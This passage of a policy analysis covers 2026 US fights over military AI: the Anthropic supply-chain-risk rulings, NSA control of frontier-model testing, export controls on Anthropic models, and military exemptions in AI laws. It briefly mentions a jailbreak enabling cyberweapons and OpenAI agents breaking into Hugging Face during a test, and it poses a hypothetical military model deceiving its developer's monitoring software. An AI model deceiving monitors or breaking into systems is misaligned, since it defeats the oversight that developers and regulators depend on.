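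On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims under the first law. The government's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't view the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

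The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing them, because Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly.

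Lin also found that nothing in the record showed what milder measures Hegseth had considered, although the law requires him to decide that none are reasonably available. That omission counts against the government under Stigler's tariff test, because the department could have simply stopped buying Claude, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Forbidding Boeing, for example, to use Claude in its airliner business would not have made any military system safer.

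The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

A month later the government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills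 Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate laws and actions. The government made that argument in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But in an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted, the D.C. Circuit traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses, while Lin traced it to Anthropic's public criticism. If the appeals court is right, the case is a purer example of a customer using its power to get the contract it wants.

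On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems while Lin's decision protected Anthropic's other business.

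### The government's case

The government's practical argument is that soldiers can't rely on a tool that somebody else might switch off or withhold, and that a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, though Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection.

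Lin's findings address the fear of a remote off switch, but not the government's argument that Anthropic, which trains every new version of Claude, could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its tests to catch this, as it would with any developer. OpenAI keeps control of its filters after deployment, so it has more ability to interfere than Anthropic had. Either the technical concern did not decide which company the Pentagon trusted, or the Pentagon was satisfied that OpenAI would not interfere against its wishes.

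The other part of the argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. If each vendor applied its own moral code, the limits on American military power would depend on which company won the contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies critical technology and "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

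This is a strong argument against letting companies direct operations, and Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but it is a weaker argument against letting them sell with conditions. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that fails to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A cabinet secretary put "any lawful use" in a memo without a vote by Congress, and its limits come from surveillance laws that mostly predate today's AI.

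### Regulation by contract

Tillipman thinks the argument over whether companies or the Pentagon should be in charge misses a bigger problem, "regulation by contract". Private agreements between the government and individual vendors now settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons that statutes would normally answer. The public can't comment on these agreements, which bind only the parties that sign them and can change over a weekend, as OpenAI's did.

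Contracts are also hard to enforce against the government. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a vendor that thinks the government has broken a contract usually has to keep working and seek money later. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that falls outside those rules, so those vendors have only the remedies they negotiated. A vendor might be able to cancel, but canceling doesn't undo past misuse. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, the government was prepared to use its powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement, because commanders depended on the model.

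The argument has limits. Tillipman acknowledges that the Constitution and surveillance laws bind the government whatever a contract says, so a weak clause does not make illegal spying legal. The OpenAI episode also shows that a contract can improve quickly under public pressure, whereas Congress might have taken years. Tillipman was writing in March, before NSPM-11 set a general policy for all military and intelligence vendors and before the two rulings on the government's treatment of Anthropic. Neither development fills the main gap. The courts decided whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, and did not have to decide how it may use the AI it buys.

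### What reached civilians

The clearest civilian effects came from the designation rather than the clause. Federal offices with no military role lost access to Claude for weeks, and some of their contractors changed suppliers. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" across their industry. One of these groups, CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA represents technology companies, which want to avoid such risks, but its worry is plausible.

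The effect on other developers is harder to see. A group of 38 people who work on AI warned the California court that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. If a company quietly drops a restriction for fear of the same treatment, there may be no record of it. Civilian customers pushed the other way, rewarding Anthropic for refusing and embarrassing OpenAI into rewriting its terms. For a company that earns nearly all its money from civilians, their reaction can matter as much as a defense contract.

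Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the Pentagon's deliberate effort to change the terms is easy to prove, because Hegseth put it in writing. But the case for capture lacks a civilian safety rule that got worse as a result. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions were company policies, and the changes applied to military use. GSA's clause would come closer to capture if it took effect as drafted, because it would apply the Pentagon's preference to civilian agencies whose work gives them no military reason for it.

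There is also no public evidence that the clause has changed how civilian models behave. Anthropic makes a separate version for national-security users, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software can't block requests, while the commercial Claude still has safeguards that can block them. OpenAI likewise supplies the Pentagon with ChatGPT Mil instead of its consumer product. As long as developers keep the versions separate, they can loosen safeguards in the government version without changing the civilian one.

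Hegseth's memo gives developers some reason not to train separate models for the military. Vendors are supposed to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to retrain each one. The memo also makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases and rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. A developer that wants to meet both requirements cheaply might train a single model to the Pentagon's specifications and sell it to everyone.

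## Who decides how frontier AI models are tested?

Contract terms apply only to the AI that the government buys. Testing can affect a model before anyone buys it, because the results may influence when the developer releases it and who gets it first. Until June 2026, the government's main testers of frontier models were civilians at NIST. Executive Order 14409 then gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models need special attention. But the White House and the Commerce Department, not the NSA, held models back that summer.

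### The civilian testers

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The public therefore also saw only part of the civilian system's work.

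In November 2024 the institute started a task force on national-security testing. Its members came from the Defense Department, the NSA and several other agencies, but the civilian institute chaired it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026. NIST describes CAISI's mission as leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. That left classified testing to agencies with the necessary clearances.

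CAISI's main weakness was that no federal agency or AI company legally had to act on its results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, noted this while crediting the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, from its regular $10 million and half of a two-year loan. Its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

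The White House had also disrupted CAISI before the NSA gained any new power. In April 2026 it removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. In May, Commerce deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

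### What the June order gives the NSA

The order grew out of alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed its release and gave about 150 organizations a preview so they could fix their systems first. Officials then argued over whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations of such models. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that spy agencies needed to see these models early but that Commerce should also have a role.

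An earlier draft of the order would have asked developers for 90 days of access. President Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead in AI, and signed a 30-day version on June 2. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the first draft, said the change would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The shorter period benefited the AI companies, so the order was not simply a victory for the security agencies.

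Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) divides the work among several agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect government and private networks. The National Cyber Director, also listed in the table, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

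| Task | Who does it | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and CISA (for Homeland Security) | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, NIST (for Commerce) |
| Decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, director of CISA, other Defense Department officials |
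| Choose "trusted partners" that get early access | Developers and "the Federal Government" | The order names no agency |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. The order doesn't describe the tasks, but they could include finding a flaw in software and writing a program that exploits it. The decision to label a model "covered" starts with its benchmark score.

The Commerce Department employs the government's own model testers, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult the department about the label. This roughly reverses the arrangement under the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the NSA an advisory role to NIST, a Commerce agency.

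The wording leaves unclear whether the NSA director sets only the threshold for covered models or also decides whether each model meets it. The agencies have to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and the director makes "such a determination". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), who runs an AI policy nonprofit, reads this as covering each model. Under either reading, an intelligence agency decides what counts as dangerous.

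Suppose a developer finishes a model in September, plans to share it with 20 banks and power companies in November, and will sell it to everyone in January. The developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before the banks and power companies get it in November, rather than before the public release in January. The order sets no limit on how long these trusted partners can have the model before everyone else. The developer may never learn which tasks led the government to label the model as covered, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

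The developer can also refuse to take part, because the order creates no penalty. Under Section 3(c), the order can't be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit to release a model. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the developer can't refuse the "covered" label. The NSA could test a model already on the market and label it covered without asking anyone. The label has no legal consequence under the order, though customers, investors and other agencies might still react to it.

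### Who held models back

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. The National Cyber Director's office and Commerce both had a claim to the work, because the order required the NSA to consult the director, among others, and Commerce kept the staff who knew how to run the tests.

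Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, a June 30 release from his office, he addressed his letter to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser, though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Budd called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise critical and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, so he was not asking for the NSA's removal.

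NIST lists several of the center's publications from after the pause, though an AP story carried by ABC News in November reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. They include assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites another, a July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI ran with the British institute. In November the center also asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much AI help improves what a person can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

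All three models in these assessments are Chinese. A hospital choosing software can therefore read the government's assessment of a Chinese model but not of the newest American ones, which it is more likely to buy. Khanna also complained that the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI to study them in its AI plan.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licenses, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. In a letter, it told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

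Commerce did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it was probably the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under those rules, Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without public comment. Rozenshtein finds it plausible that the rules cover the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but is less sure that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export. Commerce's action was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

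The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because the government didn't publish a technical assessment.

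Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall was briefed on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested it days earlier, but the test results had little effect. Transformer also cites a list from Politico that adds the National Cyber Director, Commerce officials and White House aides. Neither list includes anyone from the Defense Department or the NSA. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, but his approval isn't evidence that he helped bring it about.

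DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on June 24 that the White House's actions had left some NSA staff unable to use the model. A defense customer that controlled the rules would be unlikely to have cut off its own access.

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science adviser's, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

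OpenAI began the limited release on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps, together with the action against Anthropic, amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The think tank has long opposed the administration, but its narrower claim that licensing exists in practice is hard to dispute, because OpenAI waited for permission to launch a product. The NSA may have helped with the tests, since Lutnick wanted every relevant agency's approval. But the request came from the White House, more than a month before the order's deadline for the NSA's benchmark.

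By late October the civilian unit had been renamed CAISSI, which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the center might gain prominence and money. The critics were worried about capture by politicians or developers, and the reported arrangement gives the military no new role.

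### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for developers by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials reviewed the final version with a group of invited companies but did not let them copy or photograph it, so the participants have had to rely on memory.

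Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A closed model stays on its developer's own computers, whereas anyone can download an open model. The sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers, "you know what I mean".

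The order sorts models by hacking ability, while the "national security risk" in this reported definition could also include help with biological weapons or something else. The reported definition also excludes open models, while the order makes no exception for them. This exclusion leaves a gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one. Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models, would probably not have volunteered for an American review anyway.

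The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise than the definition, which would help the agency apply the rule consistently, but a small company couldn't use it to work out whether its next model needs a review. Companies that have already been through the process are the most likely to know, which gives the biggest developers an advantage over newcomers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about being left out, although Axios's sources expected the framework to skip many companies with less advanced systems.

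Other reported terms protect developers. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log everyone who did. Companies were encouraged to submit models close to their public release instead of early versions. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would conduct the review, so the NSA's power over the label does not seem to extend to the whole review.

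Axios found that the framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release. The gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Benchmarks of hacking ability don't fill this gap, because they measure what a model can do when asked, not what it does unexpectedly.

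The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute has found flaws in American models that the American center missed or did not report.

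### A tester that is also a buyer

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that Kosiba did not name the companies taking part in the testing program. The agency wants access partly to speed up its own AI purchases, according to Bennet's *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (2026).

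The NSA has good reasons to see many models. It has to compare models to judge whether one is unusually dangerous, and it defends military networks against attackers who will use whatever is available. But the same access helps it, as a buyer, decide which models it wants. The Army was also both buyer and judge when it tested the Bradley, though its bias would have been toward passing a vehicle it had already paid for. An intelligence agency might instead value the skill it is supposed to treat as a hazard, because a model that breaks into computers easily is useful for spying as well as dangerous to hospitals.

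Suppose the NSA receives such a model 30 days before any trusted partner. Its analysts could use the time to write a careful assessment, or to find flaws in foreign software and keep them for espionage. The order partly addresses this risk by making access subject to "use" requirements and rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The "use" requirements are supposed to be in the framework, which the public can't read. If they forbid the NSA to use a model under review for its own operations, the conflict of interest is much smaller.

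The order also gives Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, which the NSA and other agencies help to set up. Treasury's lead could mean that more flaws are repaired rather than kept for espionage, because Treasury has banks to protect and no spies who would benefit from leaving a flaw open.

### Test methods for military AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security work. Section 5(f) gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does the job its users need. The methods had to go to the White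 House science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before publication "where appropriate".

No public version of the test methods had appeared by early December. The NSA's list of releases about frontier models includes a September warning that Chinese companies were copying American models by training on their answers, but nothing on test methods. The agencies may still have met their deadline, because the memorandum required them only to submit the methods, and the White House can keep some or all of them private.

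These methods are for AI in the national security agencies' own systems, and it is reasonable for those agencies to write them. A commander choosing software for a submarine has needs that a civilian laboratory can't easily judge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the wider plan as giving the agencies their own assurance system, with benchmarks, a test range and dedicated researchers. It also argues that Congress should not let the executive alone set the limits on surveillance.

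The methods could still reach civilian AI. The memorandum tells officials to make the rules for national security systems as consistent as appropriate with those for other government systems, which could move military practice toward civilian practice or civilian practice toward military practice. Developers who build their tests around what the Pentagon wants may also use those tests for everything they sell. Outsiders would have to read the methods to know whether this had happened. By contrast, anyone could comment on CAISI's draft guide to benchmark evaluations earlier in 2026 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

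### Is the secrecy justified?

Hickok mainly objects that one agency, whose culture depends on secrecy, judges the most powerful AI systems by a standard that nobody outside can check. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The order gives the Government Accountability Office no role and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. The NSA could set the threshold too high and let a dangerous model escape review, or set it too low and delay a harmless one, and the public would not find out about either mistake.

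The secrecy is also a practical problem abroad, where Hickok doubts that many governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. The NSA's history with Dual EC gives those governments reason to distrust it.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the benchmark's tasks would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok concedes. Publication would also let a developer train a model to do well or badly on those tasks.

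Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The NSA could likewise keep its tasks secret while disclosing how many models it had reviewed, how often it had called one covered, and which offices had disagreed. The White House has an even weaker case for withholding the framework, which is not classified (The Next Web) and would not reveal any hacking tasks if published. Neither kind of secrecy shows that the NSA was hiding something, because the order set the secrecy rules for the benchmark and the White House chose to withhold the framework.

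Some dangerous subjects are handled differently. In October, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The comparison is imperfect, because a chemistry test reveals less about what American intelligence can detect.

The administration's defenders also point out that the scheme is voluntary. According to Just Security, the president could not have created a permit system without a statute, and courts would have quickly stopped an attempt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the voluntary benchmark as an advance, since any future law would need a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous. It also describes the benchmark as a stronger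 basis for model review than President Biden's 2023 order.

The export-control letter weakened the claim that the scheme is voluntary. A developer that has watched Commerce take a competitor's best products off the market can't be sure that declining a review is safe. A source told Axios that companies join to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials outside the NSA apply this pressure, but the NSA benefits because frightened companies are more likely to hand over their models.

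Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, someone alleging capture could argue that policy moved away from the public interest when a classified benchmark took priority over published civilian reports. The public might still be safer if the NSA's tests are much better than CAISI's, which is possible given the two agencies' resources. There is also no proof that the NSA caused the change. Reporters have described a dispute over whether intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should lead, but nobody has published a document showing that the NSA asked for control of the threshold or for the pause in CAISI's reports. The list of covered models might be the most revealing evidence, but it is also secret. If the NSA labeled the models it wanted to buy and ignored equally capable ones, the label would be serving the agency's purchasing.

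## Which military uses do AI laws exempt?

Reviews under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary, but the European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed binding AI laws. Most of these laws contain a military exemption, which excludes military, defense or national-security activity. An exemption can depend on how an AI system is used, why its developer built it, or the terms of a government contract. Defense customers can stretch some of these exemptions much more easily than others.

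### The wording

| Law | Exemption | What is exempt | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | A use, whoever carries it out | The supplier or user |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National defense is outside the treaty; states need not apply it to the protection of their national security | Two fields of activity | Each state that joins |
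| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4 | AI developed and used only for defense or national security, as a decree specifies | A type of system | The government, by presidential decree |
| California's SB 53 | The law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract | A conflicting duty | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general military exclusion | No customer as such | Not applicable |
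| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless the AI helps decide on jobs or housing | A contract | The contractor |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 | AI that forms part of a national security system | A system | The agency that runs it |

The EU's exemption, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private company that analyzes satellite images for an army is as exempt as the army. It applies only "where and in so far as" a system serves the listed purposes, so the same system can be exempt for one job and covered for another.

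Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, covers systems that move between military and other uses. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, a system sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military purposes. The Act does apply when someone uses a military system for other purposes. For example, if soldiers lend a battlefield surveillance tool to police for crowd control at a football match, the police have to make sure that the tool complies.

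The opening of Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* excludes systems used for military, defense or national security purposes, but omits the article's word "exclusively". Suppose a port runs one camera system that protects a naval dock and also catches cigarette smugglers. A ministry that wanted the whole system exempt would prefer the recital's wording. A court should follow the article, because recitals can't override a law's operative text. The port would then have to comply at least for the smuggling work.

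The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization with more members than the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its AI convention. The convention excludes defense entirely, which follows from the organization's 1949 founding statute. States can choose whether to apply the convention to national security. A state that doesn't must still act consistently with international human rights law and respect its own democratic institutions, so its intelligence services are exempt from the convention's AI rules but still bound by older human-rights treaties.

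South Korea's exemption is narrower as written. The Korean text joins "developed" and "used" with a dot that most naturally means "and". On that reading, an AI system would have to be military from the start to be exempt, and a decree would also have to list it.

California's SB 53 regulates AI developers, not their customers. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A clause on federal contracts removes a duty only where the developer can't comply with both the duty and the contract. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer doesn't have to plan for harm that the military lawfully causes with its model. New York's RAISE Act, which the state revised to follow California's law more closely, also regulates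 developers.

Colorado's original act would have exempted any work under a Defense Department contract, except work involving jobs or housing. The exception shows that legislators had considered effects on civilians, since a contractor's hiring software affects them in the same way as any other company's. The legislature has since revised the act, so the clause is mainly useful as an example of how broad a contract exemption can be.

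M-25-21 is an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies, not a statute. It requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. National security systems are exempt, but the statutory definition of these systems excludes software for routine business such as payroll and personnel management. The civilian rules therefore cover the Pentagon's payroll software but not software used to command troops. Other exemptions could make the same distinction.

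### One model, four customers

Suppose a developer sells the same general-purpose model to four customers. A hospital uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, a military planning office to choose routes for an armored brigade, a domestic intelligence agency to search intercepted messages for signs of a terrorist plot, and a border police force to estimate which travelers are likely to stay illegally. In the California version of this example, the last three customers are federal agencies.

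| Customer | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | High-risk duties | Developer's duties only | High-impact duties |
| Military planning office | Use exempt | Developer's duties, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Exempt only if built solely for defense or security, and listed by decree |
| Intelligence agency | Use exempt | As for the planning office | As for the planning office |
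| Border police | High-risk duties | As for the planning office | Probably high-impact for criminal investigations, less clearly for routine checks |

In the EU, the company that turns the model into a triage tool has to manage its risks, test its accuracy and document how it works. The hospital has to keep the tool's logs and assign trained people to supervise it. Border tools that assess the risk of illegal migration are on the same high-risk list. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and delayed them until December 2027.

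The border police might argue that they screen travelers for national security. That argument could succeed for a tool used only to find terrorists, but one that also flags travelers likely to overstay is not exclusively for national security. The intelligence agency would also lose its exemption if it used its search tool to help city police solve burglaries.

California's rules look almost the same for every customer because they apply before the sale. The developer publishes one framework and one report for the model, whether it sells the model to a hospital or the Pentagon. A substantially modified military version would need its own report, though the developer may redact details to protect national security. The contract clause depends on who the customer is, not what it does, so a federal veterans' hospital could trigger it as easily as an army headquarters.

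The clause matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose the military version of the model deceives the developer's monitoring software during a test on a classified network, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 would require the developer to report this to the state, but the contract might forbid it to disclose anything about the test. If the information were classified, federal secrecy law would override the state's rule. Under SB 53's clause, an ordinary confidentiality term could have the same effect even if the information were not classified. Of the exemptions in the table, the ones that depend on contracts are the easiest for a defense customer to enlarge, because it helps write the contract.

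In South Korea, companies that offer high-impact AI services, including medical ones, must manage the risks, explain the results as far as they can and provide human supervision. Read literally, the law's military exemption covers only AI built solely for defense, so a general-purpose model would not qualify even when used in a military planning office. This might matter little to the office, since the law mostly regulates businesses that develop AI or build services on it, not organizations that use it for their own work. It would mainly affect the developer, which couldn't avoid its duties by pointing to a military customer.

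### Does the EU exemption cover models?

The EU exemption applies to "AI systems", meaning finished tools that people use. The Act regulates the underlying general-purpose models separately. Article 2(1), as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, lists companies that market "general-purpose AI models" alongside companies that supply AI systems. Model developers must document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents.

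In the example, the sale to the hospital is enough to count as offering the model on the EU market, so the developer owes all of these duties. The later sales to the planning office and the intelligence agency don't cancel them. The law therefore gives some protection to a defense ministry that buys a commercial model, even though it doesn't apply to the ministry's own use.

The Act is less clear about a model that a developer makes only for a defense ministry. The wording suggests that the model duties still apply, because the exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", while the military exemption mentions only systems. Legislators could have used the same phrase to exempt military models. But the ministry could answer that, under its own terms, the Act does not affect national governments' powers over national security, and that requiring documents about a secret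 model would affect them. It could also argue that a model built to order for one ministry never reaches the market.

The literal reading is probably right for commercial models but doubtful for secret ones. If courts accepted the ministry's argument, developers would have reason to make separate military versions, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov and OpenAI does with ChatGPT Mil.

### How the EU exemption grew

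The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an exemption in April 2021 for systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The proposal did not mention national security. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) compares that wording with a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate. ECNL, a nonprofit that works on civil-liberties law, wanted an amendment to clarify the Act's scope.

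The Slovenian text added national security. In December 2022 the Council adopted a broader version, which covered private companies as well as public bodies and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 limited the exemption to military purposes. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, the institutions settled the final wording in the last stage of their talks. It kept the Council's inclusion of national security and private companies, and restored "exclusively" in the article but not in the recital's opening sentence.

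National governments therefore asked for the wider exemption. The journalism group Investigate Europe reported in 2025, from records of closed Council meetings, that France had pushed especially hard for it. This is evidence that governments acted deliberately, but it does not show which ministries or agencies drove their positions. A police or intelligence service may have had more interest in the national-security wording than an army did.

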